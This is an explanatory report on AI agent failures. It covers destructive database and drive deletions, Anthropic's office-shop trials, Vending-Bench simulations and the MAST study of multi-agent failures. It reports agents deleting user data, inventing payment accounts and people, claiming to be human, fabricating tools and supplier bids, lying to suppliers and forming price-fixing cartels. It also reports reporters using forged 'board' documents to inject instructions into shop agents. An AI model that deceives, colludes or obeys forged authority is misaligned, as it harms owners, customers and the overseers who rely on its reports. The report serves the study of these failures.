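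In a **dry run**, the scaffold runs the command provisionally, counts the affected records and cancels it. The count is 1,240, but the user expected 40. If the count exceeds a preset limit, code can stop the command without asking anybody. Replit applies a related check when a user publishes an app, because publishing carries changes to the structure of the development database over to the live one. It flags changes that could remove data and lets the user try the app on a temporary copy of the live database.

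With an approval step, a person sees the request before it runs. They have a fair chance of noticing the mistake if the message reads "Delete all 1,240 contacts from the live database". They have much less chance if they see only the database command, because the mistake is something missing from it.

With **soft deletion**, the database marks the contacts as deleted and hides them, but keeps them for about a week. When someone notices that the app looks empty, they can restore the contacts. Replit keeps a removed production database for seven days in this way, but this does not cover individual records deleted from a database that is still in use. Soft deletion also doesn't help if the agent has another command that deletes data permanently. On Tassos's computer, the agent's command bypassed the Recycle Bin.

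**Reading the state back.** After the command, the scaffold counts the remaining contacts and finds none instead of 1,200. The check cannot restore the contacts, but it stops the agent from reporting success or taking further steps on a false assumption. With Gemini CLI, the same check would have prevented the loss, because the first failed command was harmless and only later ones destroyed files.

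With a **tested backup**, staff can restore the database to its state just before the command and lose only what users have entered since. The agent must not have permission to alter the backup, and staff must have practised restoring it so that they learn what it omits before an emergency. Replit warns that its ordinary rollback leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects the database, and that production data needs a separate procedure. On the company's Core plan, that procedure can go back seven days, according to Replit's *Data recovery*.

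Vanlightly suggests keeping a journal of every operation and storing data in versions that nothing can overwrite. He also doubts that an agent should attempt the recovery itself, because the misunderstanding that led to the damage may also spoil the repair. If Lemkin had followed the Replit agent's advice, he would have gone without data that he could restore.

The argument for these safeguards rests mainly on reconstructing known accidents, as here, to work out what would have stopped them. Such reconstructions do not measure how often each safeguard fails in daily use. The first three safeguards still have a clear advantage over an instruction in the prompt, because they work even when the model makes the wrong choice.

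### Approval by habit

A common objection to approval steps is that people soon stop paying attention to them. The user who lost the C: drive in July 2026 wrote that Antigravity often asked for permission, that the requests were normally harmless, and that the system "essentially conditions the user to click 'approve.'" The same user had earlier reported that the deletion ran without any confirmation, so habit may not have caused that loss. The description of the habit is still believable, but it is one person's experience, not a measured approval rate. Even a rate of nearly 100% would not prove carelessness if nearly all the requests deserved approval.

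Users' attention fades when almost every permission request is harmless. If an agent asks for permission 100 times a day and one request in 10,000 is disastrous, its user will see a disastrous request about once every 100 days. If the agent asks only about the 1% of actions that are hard to reverse, the user gets one question a day and about one in 100 is dangerous, so the user has a much better reason to read each one.

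That is the main argument for scaling approval to how reversible an action is. A company might set its rules like this:

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Check before it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Read live data through a read-only copy | Nothing to undo | None |
| Edit code in a sandbox | Yes, from a history stored elsewhere | None; a person reviews the result before release |
| Soft-delete 40 test contacts | Yes, for a week | None below a preset number of records |
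| Remove a column from the live database | Only from a backup, losing newer entries | Dry run and one person's approval |
| Email every customer | No | One person reads the message and the list of recipients |
| Permanently delete the live database | Only if a separate backup survives | Two people's approval and a waiting period |

Users are also less likely to turn off permission requests if the agent makes fewer of them. Fortune reported in 2026 that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users decide which actions need permission, and that some developers prefer more autonomy partly because it saves time. If a tool asks about every harmless file edit, people are more likely to choose settings like the one Tassos used.

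The approval question should also describe the command's effect in plain language. Tassos knew only a little web programming and might have approved "rmdir /s /q d:\" if Antigravity had asked him. A user needs no technical knowledge to understand "Delete everything on drive D:, including files outside this project". Ordinary code should generate that description from the actual path, because if the model had mistaken the drive for the project folder, the same error would appear in a description it wrote.

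A second approver offers some protection when one person approves out of habit, although both may approve without reading. The agent's permissions also need to enforce the two-person rule. Kiro normally needed two people to approve its changes, according to Briefly, but in December it had broader access than anyone had intended.

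## Anthropic's office shop: poor judgement over weeks of work

In spring 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money. Unlike the damage at Replit, which came from a single command, the losses came from many small decisions about prices and discounts, most of which pleased the customer who had asked for them.

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published that June, describes the trial. Anthropic ran it with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by letting them run businesses. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Under its standing instructions, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, had to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

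Claudius could search the web, keep notes, change prices at the checkout and talk to customers on Slack, the office's messaging service. It could also email Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the refrigerator for an hourly fee. Andon Labs also played the wholesaler without telling Claudius, and the email tool could not reach anybody outside the experiment. Claudius needed the notes because the shop's full history would not fit into the model's context.

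Claudius did parts of the job well. When an employee asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers. It took up a suggestion to sell unusual items by pre-order, and it refused requests for instructions on making harmful substances.

### The errors of the first month

Claudius's costliest error was selling below cost. An employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, a small and very heavy block of metal, and colleagues began ordering metal items too. Claudius quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most sharply when it bought a large number of them to sell for less than it had paid. Of the seven failure modes in *Awesome AI Agent Failures*, plan generation failure fits best, because the agent did the steps in the wrong order.

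The agent, Claudius, granted discounts on request, a case of goal misinterpretation in which it pursued the customer's satisfaction instead of the shop's profit. Employees talked it into issuing numerous discount codes, and other customers used those codes to bargain down prices it had already quoted. It gave away some items, including a tungsten cube. It also passed up easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit.

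For a time, Claudius told customers to send payments to a Venmo account it had made up. This is a response hallucination, and it is simple to prevent because the scaffold can insert the account details as fixed text, as it can with an approved refund policy.

Claudius also failed to retain what it had apparently learned. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off until one of them pointed out that they made up 99% of its customers. It agreed, announced a plan to abolish discount codes, and was offering them again within days. None of the seven labels describes this relapse well. Anthropic names memory as a substantial problem but does not publish the trace of this episode, so the cause is unclear. Better notes would help if the agent lost the plan from its context, but not if it still had the plan and gave in to the next customer anyway.

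On March 31, 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah, an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home address of the cartoon family in The Simpsons. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. Its notes then recorded a meeting, which never took place, in which security said the whole thing was an April Fool's joke. After that, Claudius stopped claiming to be a person.

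The episode began with a response hallucination, and later messages built on it, much as the agent that had renamed its own account "Alex Turner" kept waiting for a reply. A second invention happened to end the errors. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode, but notes that it had told Claudius some untrue things about the set-up, for example that it was sending emails when its messages were going through Slack.

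### How small favours add up

Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. Developers train such models partly by rewarding replies that people rate highly, but people usually rate a single conversation, so the ratings rarely reflect how a month of such replies would affect a shop's bank balance.

If a drink costs the shop $2 and sells for $3, a 25% discount lowers the price to $2.25 and the profit from $1 to 25 cents. Within a single conversation, agreeing to the discount costs only 75 cents and avoids disappointing a customer, but 400 such discounts cost $300. The customer's request is also the newest and most specific text in the context, whereas the profit goal is a general sentence in the standing instructions, and nobody in the conversation argues for it.

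The same problem appeared in other shops and with other models. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, run by agents based on six models. Together they had sold more than $14,000 of goods, but no agent had made a meaningful profit, even with regular intervention by Andon Labs staff. Agents gave discounts even when explicitly told not to. One based on GPT-5 made up a tool for filling Amazon shopping carts and, when challenged, gave a fictitious name and list of inputs for it.

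In the most extreme case, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 announced a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1, and agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. A customer bought $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then persuaded the agent to let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. Another customer had asked the agent to include trust and business scores in every message, and it seemed to pursue high scores instead of profit. When someone questioned the finances, the agent estimated its costs at $493,345 against $40 of revenue. It asked Andon Labs for guidance, in a message that still described the $1,000 as a major injection of cash, and eventually cancelled orders.

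Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its profit goal, and asking whether its plan was feasible, could counteract the stream of customer requests. That fits the helpfulness explanation, because a reminder puts the neglected goal back among the newest text. But Andon Labs did not test the reminders in a controlled experiment. Helpfulness is also probably not the whole cause, because wanting to please customers would not stop an agent from knowing that a $1 Cybertruck was impossible.

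### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a follow-up report published in December, says that weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared, although the shop still could not reliably make a profit on even its most popular items. Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 had replaced Sonnet 3.7, and the business now had two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. Anthropic had not trained a model specially for shopkeeping or added new defences against manipulation.

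| Change | How it worked | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models | Sonnet 4, then 4.5 | Better at ordinary sales; no separate figure |
| Customer records | Software tracked customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders | No separate figure |
| Visible costs | The agent could always see what it had paid for its stock | Intended to prevent sales at a loss; no separate figure |
| Payment links | The agent could collect payment before ordering | Less risk of unpaid orders; no figure |
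| Required procedures | The agent had to research price and delivery time before answering a product request | Higher, more realistic prices and longer quoted waits; among the most effective changes |
| Supervising agent | A "CEO" set targets and ruled on financial requests | About 80% fewer discounts and half as many giveaways, but three times as many refunds and twice as much store credit |
| Merchandise agent | A separate agent designed and ordered clothing and other branded goods | Many of its products made a decent profit |

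The required procedures were still instructions in a prompt, which a model can ignore. They probably worked better than the general instruction to make a profit because they specified what to do and when. Once the agent has looked up a supplier's price, that price is in its context when it chooses what to charge. Anthropic compares the procedures to bureaucracy, which preserves an organisation's memory of earlier mistakes.

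The supervising agent, a CEO named Seymour Cash, was much less useful. It refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell, but the shop lost the full price of an item whenever it gave a refund or store credit. Anthropic published these changes as ratios, without the underlying amounts, so outsiders cannot calculate whether the shop became less generous overall. The company concedes that the shop may have started to make money despite Seymour Cash's supervision.

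Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. The two sometimes exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence", until Anthropic wrote stricter prompts. In one business update, Cash reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and put the gap at $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low. The merchandise agent did better, and Anthropic partly credits the clear division of work between it and Claudius. Andon Labs also bought a laser etching machine so it could engrave tungsten cubes itself, which made it much easier to sell some of them at a profit.

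### Better models or better tools

The shop did improve, but the trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from the models, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and prompts over the same months. Anthropic acknowledges that there was no clear boundary between the phases. Employees also grew tired of pressing for discounts, so some of the fall in discounts may reflect fewer requests.

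A better test would run Sonnet 3.7 with the new tools and Sonnet 4.5 with the old ones, and compare both with the two original combinations. Each combination would need to handle the same requests several times, since a bad design could do well in one month by luck. This would have to be done in a simulation, because a real shop cannot repeat a month with the same customers.

Anthropic made the model, helped run the trial and chose which episodes to publish. The shop's customers were mostly Anthropic employees, many of whom enjoyed misleading the agent, and they could get some of the same drinks free from a staff refrigerator. The trial is good evidence that these errors can happen and persist for weeks, particularly since Anthropic had little reason to exaggerate them. It is of little use for estimating how often they would happen in an ordinary shop. People delivered the goods and stacked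 the shelves in both phases, and in the second phase Claudius had to check with a person before buying anything, so the shop's finances do not measure what the agent could have done alone.

Some kinds of bad judgement also persisted despite newer models and better records. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both Claudius and Cash were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. During a vote on a name for the CEO agent, Claudius accepted without evidence one employee's claim to speak for a whole part of the company, then announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected as the real CEO.

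### The trial in a newsroom

After Anthropic's employees lost interest in tricking Claudius, the company put a machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where reporters could test the set-ups from both phases. The trial lasted three weeks, according to Wilkins in *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine*. Claudius started with $1,000. At first a person had to approve its purchases, but later it could place orders of up to $80 by itself.

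Claudius at first refused outlandish requests, including one for a PlayStation 5. Then the newspaper opened the Slack channel to some 70 journalists. Over 140 messages, the reporter Katherine Long talked Claudius into a two-hour "economic experiment" in which everything was free. Another staff member convinced it that company policy forbade ever charging for goods, and it soon cut prices to zero. It also ordered wine, a live fish and the PlayStation.

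Cash stopped the giveaway. Long then produced forged documents in which "the board" suspended Cash's powers and all profit-making sales. Cash resisted at first but gave in, and Claudius made everything free again. This would count as prompt injection in *Awesome AI Agent Failures*. A second agent offers little protection if the same forged text can persuade both. As with Replit's database, a rule enforced by code outside the model would be safer, such as one that lets only named administrators change the shop's policy.

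Wilkins reports that Claudius ended about $1,000 in debt, which would mean a loss of about $2,000. A machine-written summary in OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) puts the losses in offices and newsrooms at more than $1,000, so the exact figure is unclear. The trial tested how well the agent resisted determined manipulation, not how well it handled everyday shopkeeping, and the agent failed even with a supervisor.

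### Larger businesses in 2026

Later agents resisted some of these tricks. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a test in which about 25 Fortune editors and reporters tried to mislead Vendo, an Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for a conference. Vendo rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead, but dozens of simultaneous requests made it lose track of orders and record items as bought when they were not. It ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived barely in time.

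Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, told Fortune that a year after the office machine opened he did not think humans could do much better at running it. He also said that cafés and shops were harder, and his company's own ventures support that. In April 2026 it put an agent called Mona, based on Google's Gemini, in charge of a café in Stockholm with a budget of $21,000. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that by mid-May Mona had spent more than $16,000 and taken in $5,700. Some of the spending was for setting up the business, but Mona also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suggested that earlier orders had dropped out of the model's context, so it bought things again. If so, having the scaffold show past orders before every purchase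 should help, just as showing costs was meant to help Claudius.

Luna, the agent in charge of Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, had a similar lapse. It dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts only after somebody reminded it of a policy it had written itself (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). A September report from SFGATE, relayed in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), described the shop as having no customers and losing money fast.

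### Simulated shops

Unlike a real shop, a simulation can be run repeatedly to compare results. In Vending-Bench 2, a test by Andon Labs, an agent runs an imaginary vending business for a simulated year, dealing with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000.

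Claude Opus 5 set a record with an average of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (August 2026). That is about 18% of the human estimate, which was calculated without having people take the test. Still, a gap this large suggests that people could do much better than an agent, at least when suppliers cheat and deliveries fail.

The newer models' misconduct in these tests is nearly the opposite of Claudius's generosity. Opus 5 reached its record partly by fabricating supplier bids. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. In other Andon Labs simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum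 price to its competitors and soon sold below it.

Claudius gave too little weight to profit, while these agents pursued it in ways a legitimate business could not accept. Both misread what an owner wants, which is profit made legally and without cheating anyone. Profit and good conduct can conflict. Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than several earlier Claude models but earned much less than Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Some of the higher scores may therefore have depended on deception, although the models differ in other ways too. Good shopkeeping and successful cheating can produce the same final balance, so anyone using such a test to choose an agent also needs to read the traces.

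## Failures in teams of agents: 1,642 annotated runs and an eleven-day loop

The supervisor that Anthropic added to its shop shared many of the first agent's weaknesses, and the two sometimes messaged each other all night. Other developers have built larger teams in which agents play programmers, testers and managers. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied 1,642 runs of seven such systems and sorted the failures into 14 modes, which they call the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST).

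Developers use teams to divide long tasks, run the parts at the same time and keep each agent's context short. One agent can also check another's work. But according to Cemri and colleagues, teams often do little better than a single agent. The systems in their study failed on 41% to 86.7% of tasks. The tasks differed between systems, so these rates do not show which system is best.

### How the researchers labelled the runs

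ChatDev and MetaGPT imitate software companies. HyperAgent divides bug fixing among a planner, a navigator that searches the code, an editor, and an executor that runs the code. For AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps, the researchers built a team in which a supervisor directs one agent per app. AG2 is a toolkit for building teams, and here its agents mostly discussed maths problems. Magentic-One and OpenManus are general-purpose teams.

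Six experts began by reading 150 traces from five of these systems, without a prepared list of failures to look for. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them. They described what went wrong, grouped similar problems and kept reading until they found no new kinds of failure.

Three annotators then tested the definitions. In each of three rounds, they separately labelled five traces, compared their labels and rewrote any definition that had caused disagreement. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. Kappa is (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *a* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance. It averaged 0.88 in the final rounds, which is high, but the annotators had been revising the definitions together, and the three rounds covered only 15 traces. On two systems that had not been used to make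 the list, kappa was 0.79.

Labelling all 1,642 traces by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers used o1, an OpenAI model. Given only the definitions, o1 had a kappa of 0.58 against the human labels. Adding worked examples to its instructions raised the kappa to 0.77 and the accuracy to 94%. The accuracy figure is flattering because most failure modes are absent from most runs, and the two figures together imply that chance alone would produce about 74% agreement. o1 missed 23% of the labels that people had assigned, and 17% of the labels it assigned were wrong.

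Summaries of the study sometimes overstate how much of the annotation people did. People labelled the failure modes in only 210 of the traces, but Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, writes that human experts annotated every trace. AG2, MetaGPT and ChatDev supply 1,357 of the 1,642 runs, while HyperAgent, AppWorld and OpenManus supply 30 each, so the overall results mainly describe maths problems and small programming projects.

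### The 14 failure modes

| Category | Failure mode | What happens | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Step repetition | Agents redo steps they have already finished | 15.7% |
| | Missed stopping condition | Agents carry on because they do not recognise that they should stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task | The result breaks a requirement of the task | 11.8% |
| | Lost conversation history | An agent disregards recent messages and returns to an earlier state | 2.8% |
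| | Disobeying a role | An agent does another agent's job or exceeds its authority | 1.5% |
| Coordination between agents (32.4%) | Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent reaches one conclusion and acts on another | 13.2% |
| | Task derailment | Agents drift to a different question | 7.4% |
| | Failure to ask | An agent guesses when it lacks information | 6.8% |
| | Conversation reset | A discussion starts again and loses its progress | 2.2% |
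| | Ignored input | An agent disregards what another has contributed | 1.9% |
| | Withheld information | An agent does not pass on something that others need | 0.85% |
| Verification (23.5%) | Incorrect verification | A check takes place but passes bad work | 9.1% |
| | Missing or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result, or only part of it | 8.2% |
| | Premature termination | The team stops before it has finished | 6.2% |

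The percentages add up to 100, so they are shares of all labelled failures, and the 15.7% for repetition is not the share of runs that contained it. Older versions of the paper gave different figures for the three categories (41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%), which later work such as *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still repeats.

One HyperAgent run shows the most common failure mode, step repetition. The team was fixing a bug in Matplotlib, a charting library. The planner wrote an opening analysis of the error and later repeated it word for word. It finally decided to wait for a reply from the user.

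Another HyperAgent run shows a reasoning-action mismatch. The navigator worked out why a code-checking program printed a raw error report and drafted a fix, but its message to the planner only described where the relevant code was. The planner then began investigating how to fix the error, which the navigator had already done.

In one AG2 run, two agents worked on a maths problem about ribbon that didn't say how much ribbon there was. One agent correctly replied that the problem couldn't be solved without more information. The other answered each time with the same instruction to continue. The exchange kept going because the team had no way to end a task by reporting that it couldn't be done.

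AG2 also produced a simple case of derailment. The question was how much money a man had spent at a market, and the agents correctly arrived at $4,500. They then calculated how much he had left and submitted $5,500 as the answer.

Different coordination failures can produce the same visible errors. In AppWorld, an agent in charge of the phone app did not tell its supervisor which username format the login required, and the supervisor did not ask, so repeated logins failed. The logins would also have failed if the phone agent had sent the format and the supervisor had overlooked it, but the fix would be different.

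Cemri and colleagues attribute such cases to a poor grasp of what other agents need to know. They doubt that shared message formats such as Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for communication between agents, will solve the problem, because the agents they studied already understood each other's language. Even when a standard format makes a message readable, the sender can leave out the username format.

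The category names also reflect judgements about what caused the failures. When a user asked ChatDev for a word game with a new random word each day and no fixed word list, it wrote a program with a fixed list. The researchers count this as a fault of system design, but it could equally be a model's failure to follow a plain instruction.

MAST fits some teams better than others. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looks at agents that work for different people and keep their information private. Its own list omits MAST's step repetition, lost history and conversation resets because the paper treats them as faults of agents that share a process. In a wider set of failures collected from GitHub, *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) found no MAST counterpart for 63%.

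### Repairs in ChatDev and AG2

Cemri and colleagues tried two fixes on each of two systems without changing the model. One rewrote the prompts, and the other reorganized the team of agents.

| Version | ChatDev: 32 small programs | ChatDev: HumanEval coding test | AG2 with GPT-4: maths | AG2 with GPT-4o: maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0% | 89.6% | 84.75% | 84.25% |
| Rewritten prompts | 34.4% | 90.3% | 89.75% | 89.00% |
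| New arrangement | 40.6% | 91.5% | 85.50% | 88.83% |

In ChatDev, an agent playing the chief product officer had been ending discussions before the chief executive agreed. The new prompts defined each role more clearly and let only the senior agent close a conversation. They also told the tester to look for unusual cases. The success rate rose by 9.4 percentage points. The researchers credit the clearer roles, but the instructions to the tester may also have contributed.

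The new arrangement turned ChatDev's one-way process into a cycle. Work went back for revision until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that it satisfied every review, or until it reached a maximum number of rounds. Success was 15.6 points higher than in the original. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers attribute the same gain to a check against the task's overall goal. Both descriptions may be accurate, but they leave unclear whether the gain came from a better check or from giving the agents more attempts.

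These gains are also small in absolute terms. On 32 programs, the success rates correspond to 8, 11 and 13 solved. Even if the rearranged team solved all eight of the original's programs and five more, an exact test on those five would give a p-value of about 0.06, so chance remains a reasonable explanation. On HumanEval, where ChatDev already did well, the improvement was under two percentage points.

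The AG2 experiment was stronger, because the researchers repeated it six times on 200 maths exercises. The original team had two agents, one of which could run Python code. The rewritten prompt added a section telling the agents to verify their solution. The new arrangement had a problem solver, a coder and a verifier, and only the verifier could end the discussion.

With GPT-4, the new arrangement gained less than a point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.4). With GPT-4o, it gained about 4.6 points (p = 0.03). If the researchers used the paired version of their test (the Wilcoxon signed-rank test), 0.03 is the lowest p-value that six pairs can produce, and it would mean that the new arrangement scored higher in all six.

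With GPT-4, the rewritten prompt did better than the new arrangement, and with GPT-4o the two did about equally well. On these maths problems, a third agent helped no more than a paragraph of instructions. Cemri and colleagues nevertheless conclude that rearranging the team was more effective in both systems, because it reduced labelled failures further. In AG2, that further reduction did not lead to more correct answers.

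*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) accordingly treats these repairs as plausible within the two systems and warns against copying them elsewhere as recipes.

### Verifiers that check too little

A verifier helps only if it checks what the user cares about. Many verifiers in the study had instructions to be thorough but checked little more than whether the code compiled or still contained "TODO" comments. A chess program from ChatDev passed such reviews even though it failed during play and nobody had tested it against the rules of chess.

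Sometimes a very simple check would have caught the error. An AG2 team had to find a missing quiz score from eight known scores and an average of 70. It counted ten quizzes instead of nine and answered 130, when the right answer was 60. Averaging 130 with the eight known scores would have exposed the mistake, because the result is 77.8 instead of 70.

MetaGPT and ChatDev, which have explicit verifiers, generally had fewer failures than the other systems. Compared with ChatDev, MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer failures of design and coordination but 1.56 times as many failures of verification. ChatDev's separate phases for review and testing probably explain part of the difference in verification failures.

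Runs can succeed despite poor verification. In ChatDev, incorrect verification appeared in 20% of successful runs and 25% of failed ones. In both ChatDev and MetaGPT, missed stopping conditions appeared in about 10% of failed runs and no successful ones. The groups seem to have contained only 10 to 20 runs each, so these differences are tentative, but they are still a reason to fix stopping rules early.

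A check at the end of a chain of agents may come too late. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a team that gave a confident probability estimate although the later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. In another case, the agents criticised each other's views until the correct minority opinion disappeared. More discussion between agents therefore doesn't replace checking the evidence.

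*Maat* (2026) proposes fixed checks in ordinary code at every handoff. The code can reject a message if a required field is missing or if a name or other item has changed since the previous handoff. If the phone agent's message had been required to include a field for the username format, the scaffold could have returned it as incomplete. These checks run the same way every time, and other agents can't persuade the code to skip them, but they can't determine whether a market analysis is sound.

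Using models to verify work also costs money. Splunk's *The Hidden Cost of Agentic AI* cites a 2026 study from Concordia University in which code review used 59% of all tokens. This could be worthwhile if the reviews catch serious errors, but not if they only check for "TODO" comments.

### Are better models enough?

Most of the models in the study, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old. Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models alone will not remove all 14 failure modes. They compare agent teams with human organisations, in which capable people can still fail badly if the structure is poor.

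Their repairs support only half of this claim. An improvement with the same model shows that design matters, but a better model might have fixed the same failures without a redesign.

The study's data on two open models are more informative. The researchers ran ChatDev and MetaGPT 100 times each with CodeLlama, a small model from 2023, and with the stronger Qwen2.5-Coder. Their counts add up to an average of 6.9 failure modes per run with CodeLlama and 2.5 with Qwen. Using the better model in the same systems therefore removed more than 60% of the labelled failures.

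| Failure mode | ChatDev: CodeLlama → Qwen | MetaGPT: CodeLlama → Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Step repetition | 97 → 96 runs | 99 → 35 runs |
| Missed stopping condition | 97 → 94 runs | 76 → 3 runs |
| Task derailment | 76 → 9 runs | 57 → 0 runs |
| Premature termination | 25 → 1 runs | 26 → 47 runs |

Derailment nearly disappeared in both systems. Repetition and missed stopping conditions became much rarer in MetaGPT but hardly changed in ChatDev, which suggests that ChatDev's design is the cause, though o1 may have mislabeled ChatDev's normal back-and-forth as repetition. Premature termination became more common in MetaGPT. The conjecture therefore seems to hold for only some combinations of failure and system.

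*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* sets a sensible standard, counting a failure as persistent only if a paired comparison of an older and a newer model, with repeated trials, still finds it in the newer one. Nobody seems to have run this comparison on the original tasks with current frontier models. The nearest work is *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026), which applies MAST to teams running on GPT-oss-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. These models are newer than those in the original study, but they are small and open. The paper describes "illusory coordination" in these teams and reports three separate runs of each setting to check that the problem did not come from a single training run.

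Meiklejohn summarises two other studies from early 2026. In one, MAS-FIRE, researchers introduced 15 kinds of fault into three systems. For the "blind trust" fault, they told an agent to accept another agent's instructions unconditionally. GPT-5 scored 6.3% for robustness under this fault, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.6%. Meiklejohn attributes the gap to GPT-5 following instructions more strictly, including bad ones. Teams that worked in repeated rounds also withstood faults much better than those that passed work down a single line. This supports the idea that design still matters with stronger models, although the experiment does not measure how often such faults arise on their own.

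The other study, Silo-Bench, gave teams tasks in which each agent held part of the necessary information. Across 1,620 experiments, the agents generally exchanged the right information but failed to combine it into a correct answer. Better models could well reduce this weakness in reasoning, so the result counts somewhat against the conjecture.

On this evidence, stronger models will probably remove many of the failures in MAST, and the shares in the first table are a poor guide to how a team of agents built today would fail. But the scaffold still has to provide some protections, such as a limit on how long two agents can talk. Without one, they can keep running up charges even if every reply is sensible.

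### The $47,000 loop

A widely repeated story from late 2025 fits this pattern. Four agents were helping users research market data. One asked another for help, the second asked the first for clarification, and the two continued for eleven days, running up a $47,000 bill.

Anhaia, in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, traces the story to a Medium post that the website Tech Startups then picked up. Goryachev dates the Tech Startups article to November 14, 2025. Okodi, in *The AI Agent That Cost $47,000 While Everyone Thought It Was Working*, names Teja Kusireddy as the engineer who shared the story. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) gives the fullest summary of the original post and attributes the incident to GetOnStack, a company developing a platform for running agent teams.

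GetOnStack therefore had a commercial reason to tell the story, and ZenML warns readers that the post doubles as a sales pitch. Data Party THU's *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems* repeats the post's central argument that teams need dedicated infrastructure. Commenters on Hacker News were scornful of what was probably the same article, and one called leaving agents running for weeks "incompetence and stupidity".

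The reported weekly costs also don't add up to the reported total. They were $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, which come to $25,658, or $21,342 less than the total. Okodi attributes the difference to infrastructure and computing but gives no source. That would be surprisingly large, since the extensive infrastructure GetOnStack built afterwards cost about $800 a month before any agents ran.

An eleven-day loop cannot account for four weeks of rising costs either. If the loop ended with the fourth week, it began partway through the third, so the first two weeks' costs must have come from something else, such as ordinary use.

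ZenML, Anhaia and Okodi all describe four agents, two of which were looping, but retellings have added other details. Okodi calls the four agents research, analysis, verification and summary, but says these names are illustrative. Anhaia has the verifier repeatedly asking for clarification of "section 3.2", which ZenML's summary doesn't mention. Anhaia calculated the often-quoted 264 hours by multiplying eleven days by 24.

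The amount of the loss comes from one company. There is no public invoice or trace, and no outsider has confirmed the loss. A loop of this kind is believable, though, given how often agents in the MAST data failed to stop.

### What a loop costs

Loops get expensive because the scaffold resends the growing history at every turn. If every turn adds *k* tokens, the first call sends *k*, the second 2*k* and the *n*th *nk*. The total input is

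*k*(1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *kn*(*n* + 1)/2.

For long conversations this is close to *kn*²/2, so doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the cost. The table uses 500 tokens per turn and $3 per million input tokens, the price Anhaia lists for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Turns | Input in the last call | Total input | Cost of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,000 tokens | 27,500 tokens | $0.08 |
| 100 | 50,000 tokens | 2.5 million tokens | $7.58 |
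| 1,000 | 500,000 tokens | 250 million tokens | $751 |
| 2,000 | 1 million tokens | 1 billion tokens | $3,002 |

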